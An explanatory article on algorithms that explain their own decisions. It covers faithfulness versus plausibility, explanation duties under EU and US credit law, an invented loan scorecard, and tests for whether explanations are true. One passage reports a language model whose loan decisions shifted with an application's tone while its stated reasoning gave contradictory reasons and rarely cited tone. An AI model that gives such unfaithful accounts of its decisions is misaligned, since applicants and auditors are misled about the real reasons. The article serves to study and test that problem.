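# Algorithms that explain their own decisions: design, limits and use in audits

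## What it means for an algorithm to explain its own decision

A decision algorithm is a procedure, nearly always a computer program, that takes in facts about a case and returns a decision, such as whether to grant a loan, remove an online post or interview a job applicant. Some of these programs follow a short list of fixed rules. Others are neural networks or large language models, whose behaviour comes from training on data, and their makers cannot tell why a case came out as it did just by reading the numbers inside them. A self-explaining algorithm returns both a decision and an account of the reasons for it. The idea goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. It matters more now because banks, employers and online platforms leave so many decisions to software, and the law in several fields requires them to give reasons.

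### Explanation and self-explanation

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) uses "explanation" to mean a description, which a person can follow, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. This is narrower than the ordinary sense, in which almost any clarifying remark can count. Researchers call it a local explanation because it covers one decision and not the whole model. If a bank published only how its credit model works in general, a refused applicant would still not know why their own application failed.

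On one view, an explanation should answer at least one of three questions. The first is what the main factors were, which may be payment history for one refused borrower and too little income for another. A feature attribution answers this by listing the inputs with a number for how much each contributed to the decision. The second is whether changing some factor would have changed the decision. A counterfactual explanation answers this by stating what change to the input would have changed the outcome. It also creates a commitment for the lender, because a person who hears that income settled the refusal can reasonably expect approval once that income rises. The third is why two similar cases came out differently. A bank may properly let income decide a loan, but if income counts heavily for one applicant and lightly for a very similar one, nobody can predict or trust the bank's decisions.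 A sufficient reason, which is a set of input values that fixes the decision whatever the other inputs are, is a stricter form of answer than any of these.

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) distinguishes the system that explains, S<sub>E</sub>, from the system whose behaviour needs explaining, S<sub>X</sub>. When a phone app tells its owner that the coffee machine ignored an order because it was still cleaning itself, the app is S<sub>E</sub> and the machine is S<sub>X</sub>. A system is self-explainable if and only if it is explainable and S<sub>E</sub> = S<sub>X</sub>, so a self-explanation of a decision comes from the system that made it.

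A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method that studies the model after it has made a decision. LIME, a widely used example, feeds the model many slightly altered copies of a single case, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results, whose weights serve as the explanation. This requires only black-box access, meaning the ability to see a system's outputs but not its code or parameters. A self-explanation can also come after the decision, so timing alone does not distinguish it from a post hoc explanation, although Leue and colleagues use "post hoc" for any explanation that follows its event and would call both post hoc.

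In the simplest self-explaining systems, the model is itself the explanation. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls these self-interpretable models. A small decision tree is one example, because a person can learn why it refused a case by following the case down the branches.

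For other models, the boundary of the system is less clear. A vendor could add LIME to an opaque credit model, sell the pair as one product, and satisfy S<sub>E</sub> = S<sub>X</sub> merely by relabelling. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that regulators treat the explaining system as distinct from the deciding one, since anyone can then measure how often the two agree, and a company can give reasons without disclosing how its model works. An explanation from inside the system is not guaranteed to reflect how the decision was made either. *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (Elton, 2020) discusses neural networks that examine lung nodules and output a diagnosis together with scores for visual features such as margin and texture. Their developers presented the scores as an explanation of the diagnosis on the grounds that both outputs come from a shared part of the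 network, but offered no evidence that the diagnosis depended on the scores. Wherever one draws the boundary of the system, an explanation should give reasons that had a part in the decision.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it names what drove the decision, and plausible if it convinces its reader. An explanation can have one of these properties and entirely lack the other, as a test on loan applications shows.

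Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave language models pairs of applications that were meant to differ in a single respect. In one pair, given to Google's 2025 model Gemma 3 27B, an applicant with an income of $197,930 and a credit score of 743 requested a $73,937 loan for a vacation. The model refused the request when it was written in casual language. The reason given in its chain of thought, the text a language model writes before its answer, was that the vacation was a serious warning sign about the applicant's priorities. The model approved the same request in formal language, this time reasoning that the applicant's financial strength outweighed any worry about the loan's purpose.

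Either explanation would satisfy a loan officer who saw only that one. But both applications included the vacation, so the explanations cannot both be right about it. An applicant who believed the refusal would drop the vacation, when better writing might have been enough to get the loan.

A single pair is weak evidence, because language models can answer the same question differently on two runs. The formal version also mentioned the applicant's family, so tone may not have been the only thing that changed. Over all 1,490 pairs, formal wording raised this model's approvals by 4.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.4 to 7.3), so tone, or something correlated with it, was affecting decisions. Yet the reasoning text cited tone in only 2.4% of the cases where the decision flipped.

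*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In its example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the reasons given with it for the model's real ones. The judge cannot catch the error by reading more carefully and, as the paper points out, people who understood the model well enough to catch it would not need the explanation. The decision itself may not reveal that an explanation is false either. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model can decide wrongly and report its reasons faithfully, and cites studies in which people found language models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

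Faithfulness is hard to establish because nobody can observe the decision process of a large model directly. Researchers rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the results as varying by task and model. Part of the difficulty is unavoidable, because any explanation shorter than the computation it describes leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think strict faithfulness will probably never be found, and want researchers to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use. Leue and colleagues instead define an explanation as something provably correct. Their definition suits a machine whose engineers have a verified model of its behaviour, but very little would qualify as an explanation of a language model's loan decisions.

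### NIST's four principles

The NIST report separates whether a system gives an explanation from how good that explanation is, which makes the report a convenient checklist. Its first principle, *explanation*, requires a system to supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. In a loan system, the output is the approval or refusal, and the process includes the system's design, data and workflow. The principle sets no standard of quality, so even a false or unreadable explanation satisfies it.

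The other three principles set the standards. An explanation is *meaningful* if its intended audience can understand it, so the same text may be meaningful to a developer but not to an applicant. This is close to plausibility, but a reader can understand a reason without believing it. *Explanation accuracy* requires that the explanation correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process. This is the same as faithfulness, and Phillips and colleagues distinguish it from the accuracy of the decision itself. *Knowledge limits* requires that a system operate only under the conditions for which it was designed, and only when it has sufficient confidence in its output. A program that identifies birds, for example, should report that it can find no bird when given a photograph of an apple. Elton similarly asks for a "warning light" for cases unlike the training data, and for a stated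 confidence in both the decision and the explanation.

People would not meet the principles on this list well either. In experiments on choice blindness, participants gave reasons for choices they had never made, and Phillips and colleagues conclude that people's explanations of their own decisions do not reliably meet the accuracy principle. This may reassure those who build algorithms more than it reassures auditors, who have to rely on the reasons given.

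### Explaining at runtime

NIST's principles apply to any explainable system, including one that leaves all the explaining to an outside tool. For self-explanation in particular, the fullest survey is a June 2026 review by Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*. They define self-explainability as "the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime", that is, while the system is in service, and they recognise three kinds:

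- Real-time explanations accompany the behaviour as it happens. A loan officer would see the reasons on the screen together with the decision.
- Post-action explanations come slightly later but still in time to be of use, like a letter to the applicant the following week.
- Forensic explanations look back over a longer period, when a failure is too complex to show up in a snapshot. An inquiry into a year of odd refusals would need these.

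Under this definition, an explanation of behaviour must give the important features, at least one reason, and the steps that shaped the behaviour. Beyer and colleagues therefore exclude every method based on LIME or on SHAP, a feature attribution method derived from game theory, because a ranking of inputs does not by itself explain anything. They interpret "self" more loosely, and allow a higher-level component to do the explaining as long as it becomes part of the extended system. The vendor's relabelled product would fail their test because of what its explanations leave out, though its structure might well be acceptable.

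Of the 105 studies in the review, 24 met the definition. The review also proposes a scale from level 0, no explanation, to level 5, at which a system can explain everything it has done, will do or would do. No working system in the review got past level 2, where a system recognises that some of its own behaviour needs explaining and explains it unprompted. Fitting the explanation to different readers (level 3) and elaborating when a reader asks (level 4) existed only as proposals or partial prototypes. The literature search dates from April 2025, and the qualifying studies deal mostly with vehicles and smart buildings, so the result is weak evidence about credit scoring or current language models. These language models readily rewrite an explanation for a new reader, but the rewritten version may not be any more faithful.

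### Four demands

A lender or platform that plans to rely on self-explanations has conflicting requirements. The explanations must arrive by a deadline, give as much detail as the reader chooses, and be open to revision when something turns out to be wrong. An outside auditor must also be able to use them across perhaps millions of decisions.

The deadline makes the other requirements harder to meet, because working out reasons takes time and effort that could go to the next case. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of a doctor who explains every diagnosis to a colleague and makes fewer mistakes but sees fewer patients. Readers also need different levels of detail, since a full account can confuse the applicant while a short one omits details that an expert would want to check. Revising an explanation depends on records that the system must store when it makes the decision, which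 takes time and storage space, and it leaves an auditor with more than one version of the reasons. The auditor would prefer a single fixed record in the same form for every case, which conflicts with tailoring explanations to each reader. Every further disclosure may also reveal a little more of a model that its owner wants to keep secret.

### A scorecard and an applicant

A small invented scorecard illustrates these demands. It adds up points for four facts about a loan applicant, and the lender approves the loan if the total is at least 55 out of a possible 90. Anyone can redo the sum and check an explanation of the result against the calculation that produced it, which no one can do directly with a large neural network.

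| Factor | Points available | The applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | None: 30; one: 15; two or more: 0 | One | 15 |
| Card balances as a share of limits | Under 30%: 25; 30 to 70%: 12; above 70%: 0 | 80% | 0 |
| Age of oldest account | Five years or more: 20; two to five years: 10; under two years: 0 | Six years | 20 |
| Income | 40,000 or more: 15; less: 5 | 35,000 | 5 |
| Total | 90 (approval needs 55) | | 40 |

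The applicant has missed one payment, has card balances at 80% of their limits, opened the oldest account six years ago and earns 35,000. The score is 15 + 0 + 20 + 5 = 40, and the lender refuses the loan.

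## Writing the specification: what the law and the readers require

A lender cannot test a self-explaining scorecard until someone has written down what its explanations must achieve. Each requirement needs to be specific enough to check, such as "Every refused applicant receives the main reasons in writing within 30 days", which anyone can verify from the letters and dates. If the specification says only that "Applicants should understand their refusal", two testers could disagree about whether a system meets it. The requirements come partly from the needs of the people who read the explanations and partly from the law, which in Europe and the United States entitles many refused applicants to reasons.

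### What different readers need

A chart in NIST's 2020 draft of its four principles plots response time against level of detail for four cases: an emergency weather alert, a loan application, a system audit and system debugging. Someone in the path of a storm needs one clear instruction immediately and would lose time reading about the forecasting model. An engineer looking for a bug can wait for hours and may want every intermediate value.

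NIST left the chart out of its final report in 2021, and a specification needs more than the chart's two axes. Several readers need the reasons for a single loan refusal, at different times, and no single point on the chart would suit them all. The chart also does not show whether an explanation is true or what happens when a reader finds a mistake in it.

Any short explanation leaves something out, so a measure of its accuracy has to allow for omissions. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge in the final report that researchers were still developing such measures in 2021. Hall, commenting on the 2020 draft, had reported from conversations with major lenders that firms feared spending years and millions of dollars on an explanation technique that turned out to be inaccurate or unacceptable to regulators.

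### Nine requirements for a self-explaining system

Leue and colleagues provide a fuller checklist of nine general requirements, which they condensed from a longer list in earlier research. The right-hand column below applies each one to the scorecard.

| Requirement | What it asks | Applied to the scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Producibility | The system has a means of producing explanations | Every refusal comes with reasons |
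| R2 Understandability | The explanation adds to the reader's understanding | After reading it, applicants can state why the lender refused |
| R3 Presentation | The reader can take in its form | A short letter, with no internal codes |
| R4 Content | The reader can interpret its meaning | "Your card balances are at 80% of your limits", not "utilisation band 3" |
| R5 Correctness | The explanation follows from provably correct models of the system and its context | The reasons match the points table and the facts on file |
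| R6 Goodness | It is correct and measurably helps the reader | The letter passes the tests for both R2 and R5 |
| R7 Timing | It can come before, during or after the event | Guidance before applying, reasons on the officer's screen, a letter afterwards |
| R8 Scope | It can be local or global | Reasons for one refusal, or an account of the whole points table |
| R9 Modelability | The system, reader, context and explanation all lend themselves to modelling | The lender keeps the points table and a history of what it told each applicant |

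For R5, the points table is already a complete model of the system. The context is harder to model. Leue and colleagues concede that a model of a system's surroundings always simplifies, and a credit file is such a model. If a credit bureau has wrongly recorded a payment as missed, the explanation "you missed a payment" follows from the scorecard but is false.

The list has gaps that a lender must fill. R7 calls for flexible timing but sets no deadline, and none of the nine gives the reader a way to get an error corrected. Leue and colleagues describe the set as very high-level and incomplete, and they checked it only against two imagined scenarios at a road junction. One scenario has a feature worth copying: an ambulance driver who asks a traffic system for the safest way through receives live pictures of the junction along with the route, so that the driver can verify the advice. For a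 loan applicant, the equivalent is a list of the facts the lender used.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The principal duty in the European Union comes from its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22(1) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. When a firm makes such a decision, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether those words gave people a right to an explanation of their own case. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the matter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025.

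An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which then withheld details of how it had reached the assessment. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR, but the court responsible for enforcing that decision did not know what the company had to disclose, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to the Court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.

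For designers, the word "actually" rules out a plausible but generic account of credit scoring, and it is hard to reconcile with any post hoc method whose output only loosely matches the model. But the court did not prescribe a technique or say how close the match must be.

A firm also cannot meet the duty by handing over its algorithm, which the court held to be neither concise nor intelligible enough. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) notes in its briefing on the judgment that a detailed description of every step would fail for the same reason. The information is meant to let people use their rights under Article 22(3) to express a view and contest the decision, and a file of code would not help most of them do that. Even the four-line scorecard would fall short if the lender simply sent it to applicants, because they would still have to find out which figures the lender held about them.

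The court suggested that one suitable explanation would tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and it can be calculated exactly from the scorecard. The applicant scored 40 and needed 55. Either of two changes would have secured the loan: having no missed payments would have raised the score to 55, and keeping card balances under 30% of their limits would have raised it to 65. Raising income to 40,000 would have brought the score only to 50. Reducing the balances to between 30 and 70% would have brought it only to 52, so an applicant told just to "reduce your card balances" could do so and still fall short. Arthur Cox adds that a firm may have to hand over personal data it created itself, such as the credit profile.

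Trade secrets do not remove the duty to explain a decision. A firm that believes the explanation would reveal one must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. A simple explanation also protects the firm because it is less likely to reveal a trade secret.

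The company that in effect made the decision owes the explanation. In its 2023 judgment on the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it. That is why the customer in the Austrian case could pursue the scoring company even though the phone operator had refused the contract. A lender that runs its own scorecard both produces the score and decides on the loan, so it cannot refer the applicant to another company for an explanation.

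### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation, which covers some decisions that the GDPR misses. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, must provide them. The right covers high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

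Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) argues that, despite the overlap with the GDPR, Article 86 still adds protection in a narrow set of cases. A person may have no GDPR right to an explanation when a human official makes the final decision, for instance when a public body's software flags suspected fraudsters for staff to investigate. Article 86 can cover such cases because it applies based on the system's role in the decision and does not require the system to have decided alone. AlgoSoc's main worry is that companies will declare their systems too minor to count as high-risk. The danger is smaller in credit scoring, since under the Act a listed system that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk.

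In December 2026 the right in Article 86 exists in law but has no practical effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general application date. Days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Credit assessment is among the delayed uses, according to the National Law Review. The Omnibus neither amended nor postponed Article 86, but it postponed the provisions that classify systems as high-risk, and until those apply, Article 86 covers no systems. The European Commission interpreted its original proposal this way in slides reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), and the final text leads to the same result.

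Some lenders may be exempt from the duty for much longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems already in service before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. As worded, this means a private lender that launches a scoring model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design would not have to give explanations under Article 86, even in 2028 or later. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The example scorecard might fall outside the Act if people set its points by hand, because the Act does not treat a program that only executes rules written by people as an AI system. The GDPR makes no such distinction, so for now an applicant in Europe has to rely on it.

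### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B. A lender must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and must either include the reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The statement of reasons must be specific and give the principal ones. "You did not reach the qualifying score" is expressly insufficient, so a letter reporting only a score of 40 against a pass mark of 55 would break the rule.

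The official commentary on Regulation B also says that the reasons must relate to the factors the lender actually considered or scored and must describe them accurately, so it in effect requires faithfulness. The reasons can be very short, because the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary suggests that giving more than four is unlikely to help. Lenders usually meet the duty with reason codes, and the method for calculating them depends on the model's design.

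The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, addressed complex models in circulars of 2022 and 2023. Its position was that the duty to give specific reasons applies whatever the technology, so a lender may not use a model for credit decisions if it cannot identify the specific reasons for the model's refusals. The Bureau also said that a lender may not tick the nearest item on the standard form if the real reason is something else. Circulars are guidance, and the Bureau can withdraw them without changing the regulation. However, the requirement of specific and accurate reasons does not depend on the circulars, and Regulation B contains no exception for models that are hard to explain, so a lender would be unwise to design a system that relies on their withdrawal.

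Colorado tried to go further with its 2024 AI Act, the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI. The act was due to start on 30 June 2026, but the governor signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May (Byte Back, 2026). The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Organisations using such tools will have to give notice beforehand, explain decisions in plain language, offer correction and human review, and keep records for three years, according to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*. The details of the disclosures depend on rules that the state's attorney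 general must adopt by 1 January 2027, as Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* explains.

### What the duties leave open

The four laws differ most in what they offer a person who disagrees with the decision.

| Duty | Timing | Depth | Correction | Proof of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet* | On request, normally within one month | Which data the firm used and how, in concise terms | Right to express a view and contest the decision | Must describe what the firm "actually applied"; no test |
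| AI Act, Article 86 | No deadline | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None in the article | None in the article |
| US Regulation B | Notice within 30 days of a completed application | Specific principal reasons, usually no more than four | No right to a fresh decision | Reasons must match the factors scored; no test |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notice before use; explanation afterwards | Plain language; rules due by January 2027 | Correction and human review | Records for three years |

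A letter that satisfies American law can fail European law. An American lender could list only "credit card balances; missed payment". A European applicant who asks should also learn that the lender used income and the age of the oldest account, even though that age earned full points, because the court's test covers the data used in the decision, not only the data that counted against the applicant. However, the American notice is sent without a request, so it also reaches people who would never think to ask.

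Regulation B gives the applicant no right to a second decision. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute errors in a credit report, but correcting the report does not require the lender to reconsider the application. Article 86 is the least complete of the four because it has no deadline, no route for correction and no standard of accuracy beyond "clear and meaningful".

The largest gap is in how to prove that an explanation is accurate. The GDPR and Regulation B both require the explanation to reflect the real decision, but neither specifies how a lender should demonstrate this or how much error is tolerable. Colorado's records would give an investigator something to check, but recording an unfaithful explanation doesn't make it accurate. The lenders' complaint that Hall relayed in 2020 is still fair. A lender has to write its own acceptance test, and should do so before choosing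 a model, because some models can't be tested that way.

### A specification for the scorecard

The example scorecard can be tested exhaustively. Three factors have three bands each and income has two, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations. Of these, 21 reach 55 points and 33 lead to refusal. A tester can generate the explanation for all 33 refusals and compare each with the arithmetic. In 27 of them, a single change would have led to approval. In the other six, no single change is enough, and the letter must state this instead of offering advice that would not work. The tester should also try values at the edges of the bands, such as balances at exactly 30% of their limits, where a program might put an applicant in the wrong band.

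The arithmetic cannot show whether people understand the letter, so the specification also needs a test with readers. The lender would have to defend the 90% figure used below and the decision to combine the stricter parts of several laws in one design.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Reader | A refused applicant with no knowledge of credit scoring. The loan officer and the auditor can open the full calculation. |
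| Deadline | The system stores the reasons together with the score, before anyone sees the decision. The applicant receives them with the refusal, within 30 days of a completed application. The lender answers requests for more detail within one month. |
| Depth | The letter names the factors that cost the most points: here, card balances at 80% of their limits and one missed payment. On request, the applicant also gets all four facts used, the points for each, the pass mark, and every single change of band that would have led to approval. |
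| Route for correction | The applicant can dispute any of the four facts. A member of staff checks the evidence, and the lender scores the application again if a fact was wrong. Someone with authority to overturn the refusal hears any other objection. |
| Record kept | The four facts and their sources, the version of the points table, the score, the decision, the exact text sent, the date, and any later correction. The lender keeps these for three years, unless privacy law requires earlier deletion. |
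| Acceptance test | For all 33 refused combinations and for values at every band edge, a separate program confirms that the reasons match the points lost and that each suggested change produces an approval. The test allows no errors. At least 90% of a group of ordinary readers, given only the fuller explanation, correctly pick which of several altered applications the lender would approve. |

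## Testing whether an explanation is true

The acceptance test for the scorecard compares each letter with the arithmetic behind the decision. A lender that uses a neural network has no such arithmetic, so its testers have to change the input, see what happens to the decision, and check whether the explanation fits. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that such tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so an explanation can pass one and fail another. The lender should decide on its tests and all their settings before it compares designs. Otherwise it could end up choosing settings that favour the design it already prefers.

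### Removal tests

If an explanation names the inputs that drove a decision, removing those inputs should lower the model's confidence in the decision, and keeping only those inputs should leave it about as high as before. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned both expectations into scores for models that classify text. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to its original decision when it sees the full input *x*, and let *r* be the part of the input that the explanation names. Then:

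comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a short film review that a model rates as positive with a probability of 0.7. Without the words that the explanation highlights, the probability falls to 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. If the highlighted words alone produced a probability of 0.65, sufficiency would be 0.05. The paper reverses the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, and anyone comparing published figures has to check which sign was used.

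Some models lose confidence no matter which words are removed, so DeYoung and colleagues also removed words in random order for comparison. For one model that classified film reviews, removing the words that LIME ranked highest gave a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.058 for random words. Both figures are averages over several removals, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%, so they do not depend on a single cut-off. A lender could require an explanation to score higher than the random order by a stated margin.

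A feature attribution is more specific than a list of reasons because it gives each input a score. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) describes a way to check these scores, in which the tester removes one input at a time and compares the change in the output with that input's score. Removing the input with the highest score should cause the largest change, and an input that has no effect should have a score of zero.

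A pass shows that the model's output depends on the named inputs. A failure is harder to interpret, because each of several causes can be enough on its own to produce the same decision. An applicant in the worst band on all four factors of the scorecard gets 5 points, and no single improvement would lift the total above 35. A tester who changed one factor at a time and looked only at the decision would wrongly conclude that none of the four mattered.

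### Why deletion can create unrealistic inputs

A tester can delete a word from a text, but a credit model needs a figure in every field, so the tester has to replace a deleted figure with another. Suppose the explanation for the example applicant's refusal is that card balances were at 80% of their limits. If the tester replaces the 80% with zero, the applicant receives the full 25 points for low balances and is approved, so the explanation passes. If the tester instead enters 50% as a typical value, the applicant gains only 12 points and is still refused, so the explanation fails.

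Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, and the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement value. They also proved that this happens with a model that only adds up weighted inputs. Replacing an input with zero changes the total by the input's weight times its value, which favours methods that rank inputs by that product. Adding random noise to an input changes the total by an amount that depends on its weight but not its value, which favours a different group of methods. A lender could therefore influence which method ranks highest by choosing the replacement value after seeing the results.

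The replacement may also produce an impossible case. For example, entering zero for the age of the applicant's oldest account describes someone who opened their first account today and has already missed a payment. The scorecard still adds up the points, but a neural network has learned nothing about such people because its training data contained none.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) uses a simple case to explain the problem. A developer trains a language model to rate single words as positive or negative, and a tester then replaces the word with a blank symbol that never appeared in training. The model still returns a rating, but that rating depends little on the training data and largely on accidents such as the random numbers used to start training. Any score calculated from the rating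 depends on those accidents too. The score reflects a real change in output, but people who read it expect it to reflect what the model learned.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes a partial remedy, which is to draw the replacement from values that occur together with the rest of the input. For the example applicant, the tester would use the card balances of people who match on the other three facts. This keeps the case realistic but may remove very little information. If nearly all those people also have high balances, the replacement will be close to 80% and the refusal will stand. Picard and colleagues observed this trade-off in images, where none of the existing replacements they tested both removed the information and kept the picture realistic.

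Hase and colleagues instead changed the training by adding a copy of each training example with most of its words removed, so that the model learned to handle reduced inputs. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets. A lender can do the same only if it plans to before training, and probably cannot do so with a finished model from a vendor.

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) rejects deletion tests as unreliable because a deletion may be incomplete and the altered input unrealistic. Removal scores can also be manipulated. Hsia and colleagues raised them sharply while leaving the predictions and explanations for ordinary inputs essentially unchanged. A removal test is still a quick way to reject explanations that do no better than random ones, but a high score should not be enough to accept a design.

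### Mention tests

Removal tests suit explanations that point to parts of the input. A language model's explanation is usually written in sentences, which may paraphrase the input or combine several parts of it, so a tester cannot easily tell what to delete. In a mention test, the tester instead adds something to the input and checks whether the explanation takes account of it.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, asked a language model whether a description of a scene implied that an older man was outdoors. The model was almost certain that the text did not settle the question. When they inserted the word "greyish" before "building", its answer changed to yes, with a probability of 93.8%. Its explanation cited the man sweeping the ground and did not mention "greyish".

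The earliest version of this test, the Counterfactual Test of 2023, uses only insertions that change the decision and counts how often the explanation mentions them. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) points out that this does not check whether influential words are mentioned more often than others, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating its whole input as its explanation. The paper instead correlates mentions with the shift in the model's probabilities, but vendors do not always disclose those probabilities. Siegel and colleagues simplified this measure into Phi-CCT, which needs only the decisions and the text of the explanations, and found that the two measures agree closely.

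Suppose a language model reads loan applications, and a tester inserts one word, such as "seasonal" before "job", into each of 100 applications. Each insertion has one of four outcomes. The counts here are invented.

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits the word |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changes | *a* = 15: a real influence, disclosed | *b* = 5: a real influence, left out |
| Decision stays the same | *c* = 10: a word that made no difference, cited as a reason | *d* = 70: a word that made no difference, left out |

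Phi-CCT is the correlation between the two yes-or-no answers:

Phi-CCT = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

The score in this example is (15 × 70 − 5 × 10) / √(20 × 80 × 25 × 75), or about 0.58. A score of 1 means that the explanations mention exactly the words that changed a decision, and 0 means that whether a word is mentioned is unrelated to whether it changed a decision.

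Now suppose the model mentions nearly everything: 19 of the 20 influential words and 76 of the 80 others. The Counterfactual Test would give it 95%, but Phi-CCT would give it zero, because the top line of the formula becomes 19 × 4 − 1 × 76 = 0. If the model mentions every word, *b* and *d* are both zero and the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) treats this as zero, and does the same for a model that never mentions the word, because in both cases the reader can't use mentions to work out which words were influential.

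A pass shows that, over many cases, the explanations tend to mention the added words that affected the decision and omit the others. The size of the score is harder to interpret because it depends on how often the insertions change a decision. In the example, the explanations mention 75% of influential words and 12.5% of the others. If those rates stayed the same but only about one insertion in a hundred changed a decision, Phi-CCT would fall from 0.58 to 0.18. When influential words are rare, unnecessary mentions lower the score more, so short explanations score better than long ones. Siegel and colleagues therefore ask each model for explanations of several lengths and measure how well it separates influential from uninfluential words across all of them. Rarity does not distort this second measure, F-AUROC, on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

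Phi-CCT also relies on a crude search for the inserted word. It gives no credit for a synonym, and it counts an explanation as mentioning the word even if the explanation calls it irrelevant. Siegel and colleagues insert only single adjectives and adverbs, so their tests would miss the influence of an application's tone, which affected loan decisions in the experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues. Their tests can also miss a reason that is sufficient by itself, because adding it changes nothing when another reason has already settled the decision.

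### Prediction tests

Someone who understands why a lender refused one application should be better at predicting what it will do with similar ones. Simulatability tests measure this directly. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, show an observer a case, the model's decision and a second case that differs slightly. The observer predicts the decision on the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. Two scores follow:

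simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

normalised gain = simulatability gain / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 70% to 78%, the gain is 8 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the normalised gain is about 27%. A rise from 90% to 98% is also a gain of 8 points, but the normalised gain is 80% because four fifths of the errors are removed. Normalised gain is more sensitive to chance when the observer already does well without help. If unaided accuracy is 97%, a chance difference of one point in aided accuracy changes the normalised gain by about 33 points.

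The scorecard shows why the test needs a comparison with predictions made without an explanation. Moving one of the example applicant's factors to a different band produces seven altered applications. The lender would approve two of them, the one with no missed payments and the one with balances under 30%. An observer who knows only that the lender refused the original can predict seven refusals and be right five times. A short letter that blames the card balances and the missed payment might lead the observer to expect approval after any improvement in either. The observer would then get six right, because the lender would still refuse the application with balances between 30 and 70%. The normalised gain is (6/7 − 5/7) / (2/7), or 50%. The fuller explanation lists every change to one factor that leads to approval, so the observer gets all seven right and the normalised gain is 100%.

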